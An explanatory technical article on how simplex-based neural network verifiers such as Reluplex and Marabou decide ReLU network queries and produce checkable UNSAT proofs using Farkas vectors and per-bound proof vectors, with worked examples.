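# Proof-producing simplex verification of ReLU networks

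## What does a simplex-based verifier do, and why does an UNSAT answer need a proof?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. A verifier takes a trained network and a property, such as that no input in one region leads to an output in another, and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input, whereas testing checks only a sample. One family of verifiers uses simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Some of these verifiers can also produce a proof that no input violates the property, which a second, much simpler program checks.

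The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(b) = max(b, 0). A ReLU has an active phase, where its input is at least 0 and its output equals the input, and an inactive phase, where its input is at most 0 and its output is 0. The function is linear within each phase, and simplex-based verification depends on this.

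The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five advisories ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory between the sampled points.

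A verifier answers a query about whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given region. The output region usually contains outputs the designers want to rule out. For ACAS Xu, a query might be whether the network can ever advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none does, so the designers hope for UNSAT. The problem is NP-complete even for networks with only ReLUs and simple bounds on inputs and outputs, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

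### From a network to constraints

The first full account of proofs for such verifiers, by Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, uses a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, small enough to follow by hand:

- b1 = x1 − x2, f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1, f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f2

The query is whether an input with x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1] can give an output y in [0.25, 0.5]. No such input exists, because f1 is never negative, so b2 is never positive, and f2 and y are therefore always 0. Although a person can see this at a glance, a verifier has to derive it using rules that also work for networks with 300 ReLUs.

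The encoding gives every ReLU neuron two variables, b for its input and f for its output. The network is then linear except for the two constraints f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2). The linear part consists of three equations and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The equations can be written as A·V = 0, where V is the vector of variables. To include a constant bias, the encoder can add a new variable to the equation and set both of its bounds to that constant.

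The hidden variables also need bounds. Let b1 lie in [−10, 10], f1 in [0, 10] and b2 in [−20, 20]. The variable f2 has the same bounds as y because the two are equal. With these bounds the linear part has solutions, so the verifier has to reason about the ReLUs. The 2022 paper has b1 at most 0.5, which makes the linear part infeasible because x1 − x2 is at least 1, so its case splits are unnecessary with those numbers.

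Later versions of the encoding add one more variable per ReLU. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, define it as a = f − b, with lower bound 0 and an upper bound equal to the upper bound of f minus the lower bound of b. The lower bound is safe because a ReLU's output is never smaller than its input. The example then has five equations:

1. x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
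2. −2·f1 − b2 = 0
3. f2 − y = 0
4. f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
5. f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

The extra variable lets the verifier express both phases as bounds. To force a ReLU into its active phase, the verifier sets b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0; together with a ≥ 0 this gives a = 0, hence f = b. To force the inactive phase, it sets b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0. In the 2022 encoding, the active phase required a new equation, f = b, which meant recomputing the simplex tableau from scratch. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) measured that avoiding this cut their simplex engine's running time by more than 50%. They also measured a large saving in memory, because the solver no longer has to store a whole tableau at each split. Proofs also benefit, because the number of equations never changes and so every proof vector has the same length.

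The constraint a ≥ 0 also keeps f at or above b even before the verifier has determined the phase, so the linear part approximates the real network more closely than the three equations alone would.

### How simplex searches

Simplex maintains a tableau and an assignment. The tableau holds the equations, each written to express one variable, called basic, as a weighted sum of the non-basic variables. The assignment gives every variable a value that always satisfies the equations but may violate the variable's bounds, and the algorithm tries to repair those violations one by one.

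Simplex has two operations, updates and pivots. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it. Simplex cannot change a basic variable directly, so when one is out of bounds, it first pivots. It picks a non-basic variable from the out-of-bounds variable's row, solves the row for it, and substitutes the result into all the other rows. The two variables swap roles, so an update can now change the one that was out of bounds. A pivot only scales and adds equations, so the set of solutions stays the same.

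In the example, b1, b2, y, a1 and a2 can start as the basic variables:

- b1 = x1 − x2
- b2 = −2·f1
- y = f2
- a1 = f1 − x1 + x2
- a2 = f2 + 2·f1

Every variable starts at 0. This puts the non-basic variables x1 and f2 below their lower bounds, so simplex raises x1 to 2 and f2 to 0.25. As a result, a1 drops to −2, below its lower bound of 0. In the row for a1, x1 cannot decrease, but f1 can increase. Simplex therefore pivots a1 with f1, which gives f1 = a1 + x1 − x2, and then raises a1 to 0.

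| Variable | Bounds | Start | After raising x1 and f2 | After the pivot and update of a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | [2, 3] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | [−10, 10] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| f1 | [0, 10] | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| a1 | [0, 20] | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| b2 | [−20, 20] | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| f2 | [0.25, 0.5] | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a2 | [0, 20.5] | 0 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| y | [0.25, 0.5] | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

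Everything is now within bounds, so the linear part is feasible and simplex stops. (Textbook simplex would go on to maximise some objective. A verifier only needs to know whether a solution exists.)

Simplex can also stop with failure, which means the linear constraints have no solution. This happens when a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound, or when a basic variable is out of bounds and every non-basic variable in its row is already at a bound where it can't move any further in the direction that would correct this.

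### Testing the ReLUs and splitting

A solution of the linear part may not describe a real run of the network, because simplex does not enforce the ReLU constraints. The verifier therefore checks them. In the last column of the table, the first ReLU constraint holds because b1 and f1 are both 2. The second is violated because b2 is −4, so f2 should be 0, not 0.25.

If every ReLU had passed, the answer would be SAT, with x1 and x2 as the counterexample. If simplex had found no solution, the answer would immediately be UNSAT. Neither happened, so the verifier makes a case split. It replaces the query with two queries, one for each phase of a chosen ReLU, and runs simplex again on each. Suppose it chooses the second ReLU.

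In the inactive phase f2 must be at most 0, but its lower bound is 0.25. That subquery is UNSAT without any search.

In the active phase b2 must be at least 0, but it is currently −4. After the earlier pivot, its row is b2 = −2·a1 − 2·x1 + 2·x2. Only x2 can be changed to increase b2, so simplex pivots b2 with x2, obtains x2 = ½·b2 + a1 + x1, and raises b2 to 0. This raises x2 to 2, above its upper bound of 1. Lowering x2 would require lowering b2, a1 or x1, but all three are at their lower bounds. Simplex therefore fails, and the second subquery is UNSAT as well. Since both subqueries are UNSAT, so is the original query.

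A verifier that split on the first ReLU first would have needed more splits. The inactive phase is infeasible because x1 − x2 is at least 1, but the active phase leaves the linear part feasible, so the verifier would still have to split on the second ReLU. The order matters far more in large networks, because the splits form a tree that can, in principle, have 2ⁿ leaves for n ReLUs. Verifiers therefore split late and choose carefully which ReLU to split on. They also deduce tighter bounds during the search, which can settle the phase of a ReLU without a split.

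Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex"), the 2017 system of Katz and colleagues, put this scheme into practice. It first tries to repair a broken ReLU by updating b or f to match the other, and splits only after five such attempts on the same ReLU. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, bound tightening often eliminated all the rest. Reluplex still made about 1.5 million splits to prove one ACAS Xu property on 41 of the networks, and four more ran out of time.

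Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a from-scratch re-implementation of the Reluplex procedure and has since changed a good deal. Wu and colleagues report that version 2.0 by default uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of repairing ReLUs one at a time. DeepSoI measures the total violation of all the ReLU constraints, tries to minimise it, and uses the same measure to choose the next split. Version 2.0 keeps the outer loop of solving, testing and splitting. Marabou can produce proofs, though only with some of its features switched on.

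### Why an UNSAT answer needs evidence

A SAT answer comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input and seeing whether the output lands in the bad region. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, check counterexamples this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that they discard the output a tool reports for its counterexample and recompute it with a standard runtime. A counterexample from one machine may still fail on another, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers scored the tools a second time with a tolerance of one millionth.

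An UNSAT answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and by itself it gives no input that can be run through the network to check it. Short proofs also may not exist for every UNSAT answer. NP-complete problems have short certificates for "yes" answers, but short certificates for every "no" answer would imply that NP equals coNP, and whether they are equal is a major open question.

In the competition, nobody knows the right answer to most instances beforehand, so a tool that answers UNSAT gets its points unless somebody else produces a valid counterexample. Going by the counts that Kaulen and colleagues give for each tool, the looser scoring turned 433 UNSAT answers that had passed as correct into errors, 382 of them from SobolBox. Some of these may have been marked wrong unfairly, since an output a millionth short of the bad region is not in it. But if no tool finds a counterexample,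 a wrong UNSAT answer still counts as correct. The organisers name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal.

One reason to distrust an UNSAT answer without a proof is that the verifier may have bugs. Verifiers run to more than 20,000 lines of code (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*). To find such bugs, Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks do not find, then ran four verifiers on them (*SoundnessBench*, 2024). Three of the verifiers wrongly reported some of the networks safe. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed because they share a library that assumed an average-pooling layer's stride and window size are always equal, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the bug.

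The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which wrongly verified planted instances on one network with Tanh activations and on two small vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou had also reported every instance of a different benchmark, made up of vision transformers, as verified, and those results later proved unsound. None of the four tools gave a false answer on the fully connected ReLU networks in the planted-instance benchmark, the kind closest to ACAS Xu, but the benchmark has only a few of these networks, and they are small.

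The other reason is rounding. Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, so each operation can introduce a small error. A large query can take millions of pivots, each with divisions, and dividing by a very small number magnifies any existing error. Exact rational arithmetic would avoid the problem, but Katz and colleagues estimate that it would run at least ten times slower. They gave eight simple queries to general-purpose logic solvers with a four-hour limit. Two of these solvers answered none and two answered two each, while Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the solvers' exact arithmetic and partly to their lack of direct support for ReLUs.

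Reluplex therefore uses floating point, with a safeguard. Every 5,000 pivots, it recomputes the original basic variables by inserting the current non-basic values into the original equations, then adds up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeds one millionth, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one with a short series of pivots. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard raises confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer.

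Rounding errors can lead a verifier to declare a network robust when it is not. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming rather than searching over ReLU splits with its own simplex engine. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier only just declared the network robust around it. They then took from the verifier an image that the network almost misclassified and added tiny random changes. This produced an image within the permitted distance that the network did misclassify, although the verifier had ruled out any such image.

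That attack exploits two gaps, and a proof can close only one of them. The verifier's arithmetic may give a wrong answer about the equations, which a checker using exact arithmetic would catch. But the deployed network also rounds, so it does not compute exactly the function that the equations describe, and an UNSAT proof covers only the exact equations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the paper tested.

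When simplex fails on that system, the solver already contains the evidence. In the active phase of the example, it was the row x2 = ½·b2 + a1 + x1, whose right-hand side is at least 2 while x2 is at most 1. Anyone can check that contradiction, but they can't tell from the row alone whether it follows from the five original equations, because the solver derived it through a series of floating-point pivots. A proof must let a checker confirm this without repeating the pivots. It does so with a Farkas vector, a list with one multiplier for each original equation.

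## How can one vector show that linear constraints have no solution?

Any solution to a set of equations also satisfies every equation formed by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results. So if one of these combinations cannot hold within the variables' bounds, the original equations cannot all hold there either. The multipliers in such a combination form a Farkas vector. Gyula Farkas proved that infeasible linear constraints always have one.

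### The classical lemma

Farkas's lemma concerns equations whose variables may not be negative. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, give a standard form of it. Let M be a matrix and d a vector with one entry per row of M. Then exactly one of these holds:

- some vector z with no negative entries satisfies M·z = d
- some vector p makes every entry of p·M non-negative and makes p·d negative

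The equations z1 + 2·z2 = 1 and z1 + z2 = 2 have no solution if z2 can't be negative, because subtracting the second from the first gives z2 = −1. The vector p = [1 −1] represents that subtraction, with p·M = [0 1] and p·d = −1.

The vectors z and p cannot both exist. If they did, p·M·z would be at least 0, because it is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, but it would also equal p·d, which is negative. Proving that one of the two always exists is harder. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) explains this geometrically. The columns of M generate a cone that starts at the origin. If d lies in the cone, the entries of z are the amounts of each column needed to reach d. If d lies outside, some hyperplane through the origin separates it from the cone, and p is perpendicular to that hyperplane. Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*,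 proved the lemma in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every inference by computer.

### The version with bounds

A verifier's linear constraints have a slightly different form, A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u, where l and u hold the lower and upper bounds and variables may be negative. Isac and colleagues adapted the lemma to this form in their 2022 paper.

Let w be any vector with one entry per equation. Then w·A is a row of coefficients c_j, one per variable, and w·A·V is the sum Σ c_j·x_j. To make this sum as large as the bounds allow, one sets x_j to its upper bound wherever c_j is positive and to its lower bound wherever c_j is negative:

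maximum = Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·u(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·l(x_j)

The constraints are infeasible if and only if some w makes this maximum negative. (This assumes that no variable has a lower bound above its upper bound.)

Such a w is enough to prove that the constraints have no solution. Suppose V satisfied all of them. Then A·V = 0, so w·A·V = 0. But V is within the bounds, so w·A·V is at most the maximum, which is negative. This is a contradiction, so no such V exists. The proof doesn't depend on where w came from, so if the maximum is negative, w is a valid refutation even if a buggy solver, a rounding error or a lucky guess produced it.

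Conversely, suppose the constraints are infeasible. Then the vectors A·V, for all V within the bounds, form a closed convex set that does not contain 0. Let q be the point of this set closest to 0, and let w = −q. For any point r in the set, q·r is at least q·q, because otherwise a short step from q towards r would reach a point even closer to 0. So for every V within the bounds, w·A·V is at most −q·q, which is negative.

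A proof checker relies only on the easy direction, so Desmartin and colleagues proved only that direction, for a more general form of the lemma, in Imandra, a theorem prover that uses exact arithmetic. The converse matters for the solver because without it, some correct UNSAT answers might have no vector to support them.

### The example with both ReLUs active

In one leaf of the running example, both ReLUs are active. In the 2022 encoding, which has no a variables, the active phases add the equations f1 = b1 and f2 = b2 and the bounds b1 ≥ 0 and b2 ≥ 0. The matrix A then has five rows and seven columns. The table shows A, the multipliers w = [−2 1 0 −2 0], the combined row w·A, and the bounds.

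| Row | Multiplier | x1 | x2 | b1 | b2 | f1 | f2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: −b2 − 2·f1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: f2 − y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4: b1 − f1 = 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: b2 − f2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| w·A | | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
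| Lower bound | | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound | | 3 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each entry of w·A comes from one column of A. The entry for x1 is −2·1 = −2, and the entry for x2 is −2·(−1) = 2. For b1, row 1 contributes −2·(−1) = 2 and row 4 contributes −2·1 = −2, so b1 cancels. For b2, only row 2 has a non-zero coefficient and a non-zero multiplier, so the entry is 1·(−1) = −1. For f1, row 2 contributes −2 and row 4 contributes −2·(−1) = 2, so f1 also cancels. For f2 and y, every row has a zero multiplier or a zero coefficient, so both variables drop out.

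The combined equation is therefore −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. Its left-hand side is largest when x1 is at its lower bound of 2, x2 at its upper bound of 1 and b2 at its lower bound of 0. The maximum is −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the left-hand side cannot equal 0 and the leaf is infeasible.

The later encoding keeps the variables a1 and a2 and writes equation 4 as f1 − b1 − a1 = 0. This reverses the signs of f1 and b1, so the fourth multiplier also changes sign. The vector [−2 1 0 2 0] gives −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·a1, whose maximum is again −2 because a1 ≥ 0. That bound holds in either phase of the first ReLU, so the refutation does not require the first ReLU to be active. It also covers the subquery where simplex failed earlier, in which the verifier had split only on the second ReLU.

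Many vectors can refute the same leaf. Multiplying w by any positive number gives another one, so the size of the maximum means little by itself. In the table above, [0 1 0 0 1] also works, without using the input bounds. It gives −2·f1 − f2, which is at most −0.25.

In other leaves the refutation needs the split. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which describes a newer verifier built on Marabou, uses a network with three inputs i1, i2 and i3, each in [0, 1]. Its ReLU inputs are b1 = i1 − i2 and b2 = 2·i2 + i3, its output is o = f2 − f1, and the query is whether o can be at most −2. When the first ReLU is active, adding all five equations, each multiplied by 1 or −1, eliminates every b and f. This leaves i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0, but the left side is at most 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The 0 is the upper bound that the split gives a1. Without the split, a1 could be as large as 2,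 and this combination would not give a contradiction.

### Why the bounds need no multipliers

Another common form of the lemma treats every constraint as an inequality. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses this form, writing each equation as two inequalities and each bound as one. A certificate gives every inequality a non-negative multiplier so that, when the multiplied inequalities are added, all the variables cancel exactly and a false statement about constants remains, such as 0 ≤ −2.

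For the leaf in the table, the inequality form needs 10 multipliers for the equations and 14 for the bounds, while w has 5 entries. The difference grows with the size of the network. In the later encoding, an ACAS Xu query before preprocessing has 605 equations (300 for the ReLU inputs, 300 for the a variables and 5 for the outputs) and at least 910 variables. The inequality form would need more than 3,000 multipliers, though many could be zero, while w has 605 entries.

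An entry of w can have either sign because multiplying an equation by a negative number gives another equation. One entry can therefore replace the two multipliers in the inequality form.

The multipliers for the bounds are missing from w because a checker can work them out. Once it has computed w·A, the sign of each c_j determines which bound to use, and the size of c_j determines how much of it. Desmartin and colleagues use this to convert Marabou's vectors into the form that their own checker needs. In the example, the coefficients −2, 2 and −1 call for these three non-negative quantities:

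- 2·(x1 − 2)
- 2·(1 − x2)
- 1·(b2 − 0)

Adding the three quantities to −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 cancels every variable and leaves −2. If the constraints had a solution, the original row would equal 0 there and each of the three quantities would be at least 0, so their sum could not be −2.

Using both bounds of the same variable in a certificate does not help. Adding k·(u(x_j) − x_j) and k·(x_j − l(x_j)) contributes k·(u(x_j) − l(x_j)), which is never negative when the bounds are consistent, so it cannot lower the total toward a contradiction.

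If l(x_j) is greater than u(x_j), however, the two bounds contradict each other, and there may be no combination of equations that proves the constraints have no solution. For instance, if the only equation is x1 − x2 = 0 and the bounds are x1 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ 0 and x2 in [0, 1], no value of x1 is possible, yet the maximum is 0 for every w. The lemma therefore requires consistent bounds. When the bounds in a leaf contradict each other, the solver described by Isac and colleagues gives the variable's name as the proof. In the ReLU example, the proof for the second ReLU's inactive phase is f2.

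### Rounded vectors and infinite bounds

Leaving the bounds out of w also makes small errors less harmful. In the inequality form, the variables have to cancel exactly, so a checker would reject a certificate with a slightly wrong multiplier. The bounded form has no such condition. If rounding turned the fourth entry of w in the table from −2 into −1.999, b1 and f1 would no longer cancel, and the combined row would be

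−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 + 0.001·b1 − 0.001·f1

Since b1 is at most 10 and f1 is at least 0, the two leftover terms add at most 0.01. The maximum rises from −2 to −1.99, which is still negative, so the rounded vector is also a correct refutation. A larger error, or a maximum that started closer to 0, could make the vector fail. The constraints would still be infeasible, but the leaf would need another proof.

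This tolerance disappears if a bound is infinite. If b1 had no upper bound, the term 0.001·b1 could grow without limit, and the vector would prove nothing. In general, a variable with no upper bound must have a coefficient of 0 or less in w·A, and a variable with no lower bound must have a coefficient of 0 or more, so a variable with neither bound must have a coefficient of 0. The calculation then treats 0 times infinity as 0.

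General-purpose solvers apply the same rule. The commercial solver Gurobi returns a certificate for infeasible problems, which its documentation, *FarkasDual*, defines with the opposite signs. Gurobi combines the constraints into one inequality and shows that even the smallest possible left-hand side is greater than the right-hand side, so a variable with no upper bound needs a coefficient of at least 0.

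The 2022 paper states its lemma only for finite bounds, although its general definition of a linear program permits infinite ones. The lemma still holds with infinite bounds under the sign rule, because an infinite bound is a missing constraint. Dvorak and Kolmogorov extended the inequality form to allow infinite entries in the matrix, but they needed four extra conditions, none of which can be dropped. These conditions all concern infinite coefficients, so they aren't needed for a network, whose weights are finite. A network's variables usually have finite bounds too, since a verifier can propagate the input bounds forward through the layers.

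### Where simplex gets the vector

The geometric argument shows that w exists, but using it to compute w would be awkward. When a simplex solver finds that the constraints have no solution, it already has the information needed to compute w.

Isac and colleagues write the two ways in which simplex can fail as formal rules. Failure₂ covers contradictory bounds on one variable, and Failure₁ covers a basic variable x_i that is stuck out of bounds. Suppose its row is x_i = Σ c_j·x_j, and write α(x) for the current value of a variable. The set slack⁺(x_i) contains the non-basic variables that could still move in the direction that raises x_i:

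- those with c_j > 0 and α(x_j) < u(x_j)
- those with c_j < 0 and α(x_j) > l(x_j)

Failure₁ applies if α(x_i) < l(x_i) and slack⁺(x_i) is empty. It also applies if x_i is above its upper bound and slack⁻(x_i), the set of variables that could lower it, is empty.

The 2022 paper proves that every UNSAT result amounts to one variable whose lower bound is above its upper bound. For Failure₂ this is immediate. For Failure₁, take the case where x_i is too low. Since slack⁺(x_i) is empty, every x_j with a positive coefficient is already at or above its upper bound, and every x_j with a negative coefficient is at or below its lower bound. Replacing the current values by those bounds therefore cannot increase the right-hand side of the row:

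Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·u(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·l(x_j) ≤ Σ c_j·α(x_j) = α(x_i) < l(x_i)

The leftmost expression is the largest value the row allows for x_i, so it is a valid upper bound for x_i. This upper bound is smaller than the lower bound.

In the leaf with both ReLUs active, simplex can reach the row b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2 with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. This makes b2 = −2, below its lower bound of 0. To raise b2, simplex would have to lower x1 or raise x2, but x1 is at its lower bound and x2 is at its upper bound. The row therefore gives b2 ≤ −2, which contradicts b2 ≥ 0.

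Moving x_i to the other side turns the failing row into the combination that the lemma requires. Here the row becomes −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0, the same equation as before. If x_i is too high rather than too low, the solver reverses all the signs. For example, the earlier search ended with x2 above its upper bound in the row x2 = ½·b2 + a1 + x1. That row becomes x2 − ½·b2 − a1 − x1 = 0, whose left-hand side is at most 1 − 0 − 0 − 2 = −1. This left-hand side is half of the combination that [−2 1 0 2 0] produced.

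Simplex thus gives a second proof that w exists. With suitable pivot rules, it always terminates with either a solution or a failure, and every Failure₁ comes with a refuting row.

### Reading the multipliers from a row

The solver still has to recover which combination of the original equations produced the failing row. It can do this by adding a fresh variable s_i to each original equation i and fixing both bounds of s_i at 0, which leaves the solutions unchanged. If an equation has a non-zero constant on its right-hand side, the solver can move the constant into the bounds of s_i. The tableau then starts as [C | I], where C holds the coefficients of the other variables and I is the identity matrix.

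Each s_i appears in only one original equation, with coefficient 1. So if a later row contains −2·s1, that row must include equation 1 with a total multiplier of −2. With m equations, the last m entries of any row are therefore the multipliers of the original equations in that row.

The same argument works in matrix form. A pivot scales rows and adds multiples of one row to another, which is the same as multiplying the tableau on the left by a matrix. After any number of pivots, the tableau is E·[C | I] = [E·C | E], where E is the product of those matrices. The last m columns are therefore E, and each row of E lists the multipliers that produced the corresponding row of the tableau.

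Three pivots show this in the example, starting from the five equations in the table with s1 to s5 added. Solving equation 1 for b1 gives

b1 = x1 − x2 + s1

Equation 4 is b1 − f1 + s4 = 0. Substituting for b1 and solving for f1 gives

f1 = x1 − x2 + s1 + s4

Equation 2 is −b2 − 2·f1 + s2 = 0. Substituting for f1 and solving for b2 gives

b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2·s1 + s2 − 2·s4

After moving b2 to the right-hand side, the coefficients of s1 to s5 are −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, which form the vector w from the table. Every s_i is 0, so these terms do not affect the bound on b2.

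Simplex computes these coefficients in floating point, so they may contain rounding errors. The checker multiplies w by the original matrix and computes the maximum itself, without using the pivoted row. A pivot error can therefore invalidate the solver's proof, but it cannot make a checker with exact arithmetic accept a feasible leaf as infeasible.

The maximum must also be computed from bounds that the checker accepts. A solver may tighten bounds many thousands of times during a search, and a row that fails with the tightened bounds may not fail with the original ones. In that case, the row's multipliers are not enough for a refutation, because the proof must also justify the tightened bounds.

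## How does the solver keep a proof of every bound it tightens?

When a solver tightens a bound by linear reasoning, it derives the new bound from an equation, so it can record which combination of the original equations produced that bound. This is difficult because most tightenings build on earlier ones. In 2022 Isac and colleagues solved this by giving every variable two vectors, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, which the solver updates whenever a bound changes.

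### Interval propagation

Interval propagation takes one row, x_i = Σ c_j·x_j, and uses the bounds of the variables on the right to bound the variable on the left. In the running example, the row b1 = x1 − x2 has x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1]. The smallest value of b1 is 2 − 1 = 1 and the largest is 3 + 1 = 4, so the solver can replace the original bounds [−10, 10] with [1, 4].

Two sets of bounds are now in play. The ground bounds, l and u, come from the query, a case split or an already justified lemma. The dynamic bounds, l' and u', are the tightest that the solver currently has. Interval propagation works with the dynamic ones:

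u'(x_i) := Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·u'(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·l'(x_j)

For a lower bound, l' and u' swap places on the right-hand side. The solver keeps the new bound only if it is tighter than the current one.

The method takes little computation because it needs no pivots, but it can miss the tightest bound. Suppose the example had another neuron with input p = x1 + x2, which is at most 4, and a variable q = b1 + p. Propagation gives q ≤ 4 + 4 = 8, but q equals 2·x1, so it can't exceed 6.

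A solver can perform better when it misses some bounds. In 2006, Dutertre and de Moura reported in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* on three settings of Simplics, an earlier solver of theirs for logical formulas that contain linear constraints. Simplics did best with an incomplete form of propagation that took little computation. Deriving every possible consequence of the current constraints required pivoting and took too much computation, while deriving none also worked poorly.

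### Why not store a proof of each step?

In the leaf where both ReLUs are active, interval propagation finds a contradiction in three steps. The row b1 = x1 − x2 gives b1 ≥ 1, then f1 = b1 gives f1 ≥ 1, and b2 = −2·f1 gives b2 ≤ −2. But the split requires b2 ≥ 0.

The obvious proof would list the three steps, each with the multipliers for its row and a reference to the earlier bounds it uses. In their slides for the 2022 conference talk, Isac and colleagues call this "possible, but wasteful". Many of the thousands of tightenings in a search aren't used in the final contradiction. The solver must also keep each old bound after improving it, because a later step may have used it.

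Some sequences of tightenings never end. For example, suppose the equations are q = ½·p and p = q + r, with ground bounds p ≤ 10 and r ≤ 1. The first equation gives q ≤ 5, and the second then gives p ≤ 6. Repeating these two steps gives q ≤ 3, p ≤ 4, q ≤ 2 and p ≤ 3, and the bound on p keeps approaching 2 without reaching it. A solver has to stop such a loop at some point, and until then a step-by-step proof would grow with every round.

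Earlier simplex solvers could justify their answers, but not chains like these. The 2006 solver of Dutertre and de Moura works on constraints of the same form, A·x = 0 with bounds on x, and explains a failure by listing the bounds involved. In their example, the solver derives the row s2 = 2·x + s1 when x ≤ −4 and s1 ≤ 1. Then s2 is at most −7, which conflicts with s2 ≥ −3, so the explanation is the set {x ≤ −4, s1 ≤ 1, s2 ≥ −3}. The set is minimal, since dropping any bound removes the conflict, and it is enough for the surrounding logical search to avoid the same combination again. It contains no multipliers, so a checker would have to work out how the original equations lead to the conflict.

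That solver can also compute new bounds from a row, but it uses them to decide whether comparisons already in the formula hold. A neural network verifier needs bounds such as f1 ≥ 1, which do not appear in the query. Isac and colleagues point out that earlier methods for producing Farkas vectors also did not support bounds tightened during the search.

### Two vectors per variable

In the 2022 scheme, the vectors f_u(x_i) and f_l(x_i) explain the current upper and lower bounds of x_i. Each vector has one entry per original equation and describes a combination of those equations. The bound follows from this combination and the ground bounds alone, even if the solver used dynamic bounds to derive it. All the vectors start at zero, meaning that the current bound is still the ground bound.

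Suppose the solver tightens x_i with a row e. It writes the row as Σ c_j·x_j − x_i = 0, so that x_i has the coefficient −1. Let coef(e) be the vector of multipliers that produces this row from the original equations, which the solver can read from the row's last m entries. For a new upper bound, the update is

f_u(x_i) := Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·f_u(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·f_l(x_j) + coef(e)

and for a new lower bound it is

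f_l(x_i) := Σ (c_j > 0) c_j·f_l(x_j) + Σ (c_j < 0) c_j·f_u(x_j) + coef(e)

These rules follow from how the solver computes the new upper bound of x_i. For each x_j, it multiplies c_j by the upper bound of x_j if c_j is positive, or by the lower bound if c_j is negative. It therefore multiplies the explanation of that same bound by c_j and adds it to the sum.

The table applies the rules to the three steps in the example, with the equations numbered as before.

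| Row used | New bound | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| b1 = x1 − x2 (equation 1) | b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | f_l(b1) = f_l(x1) − f_u(x2) + [1 0 0 0 0] = [1 0 0 0 0] |
| f1 = b1 (equation 4) | f1 ≥ 1 | f_l(f1) = f_l(b1) + [0 0 0 1 0] = [1 0 0 1 0] |
| b2 = −2·f1 (equation 2) | b2 ≤ −2·1 = −2 | f_u(b2) = −2·f_l(f1) + [0 1 0 0 0] = [−2 1 0 −2 0] |

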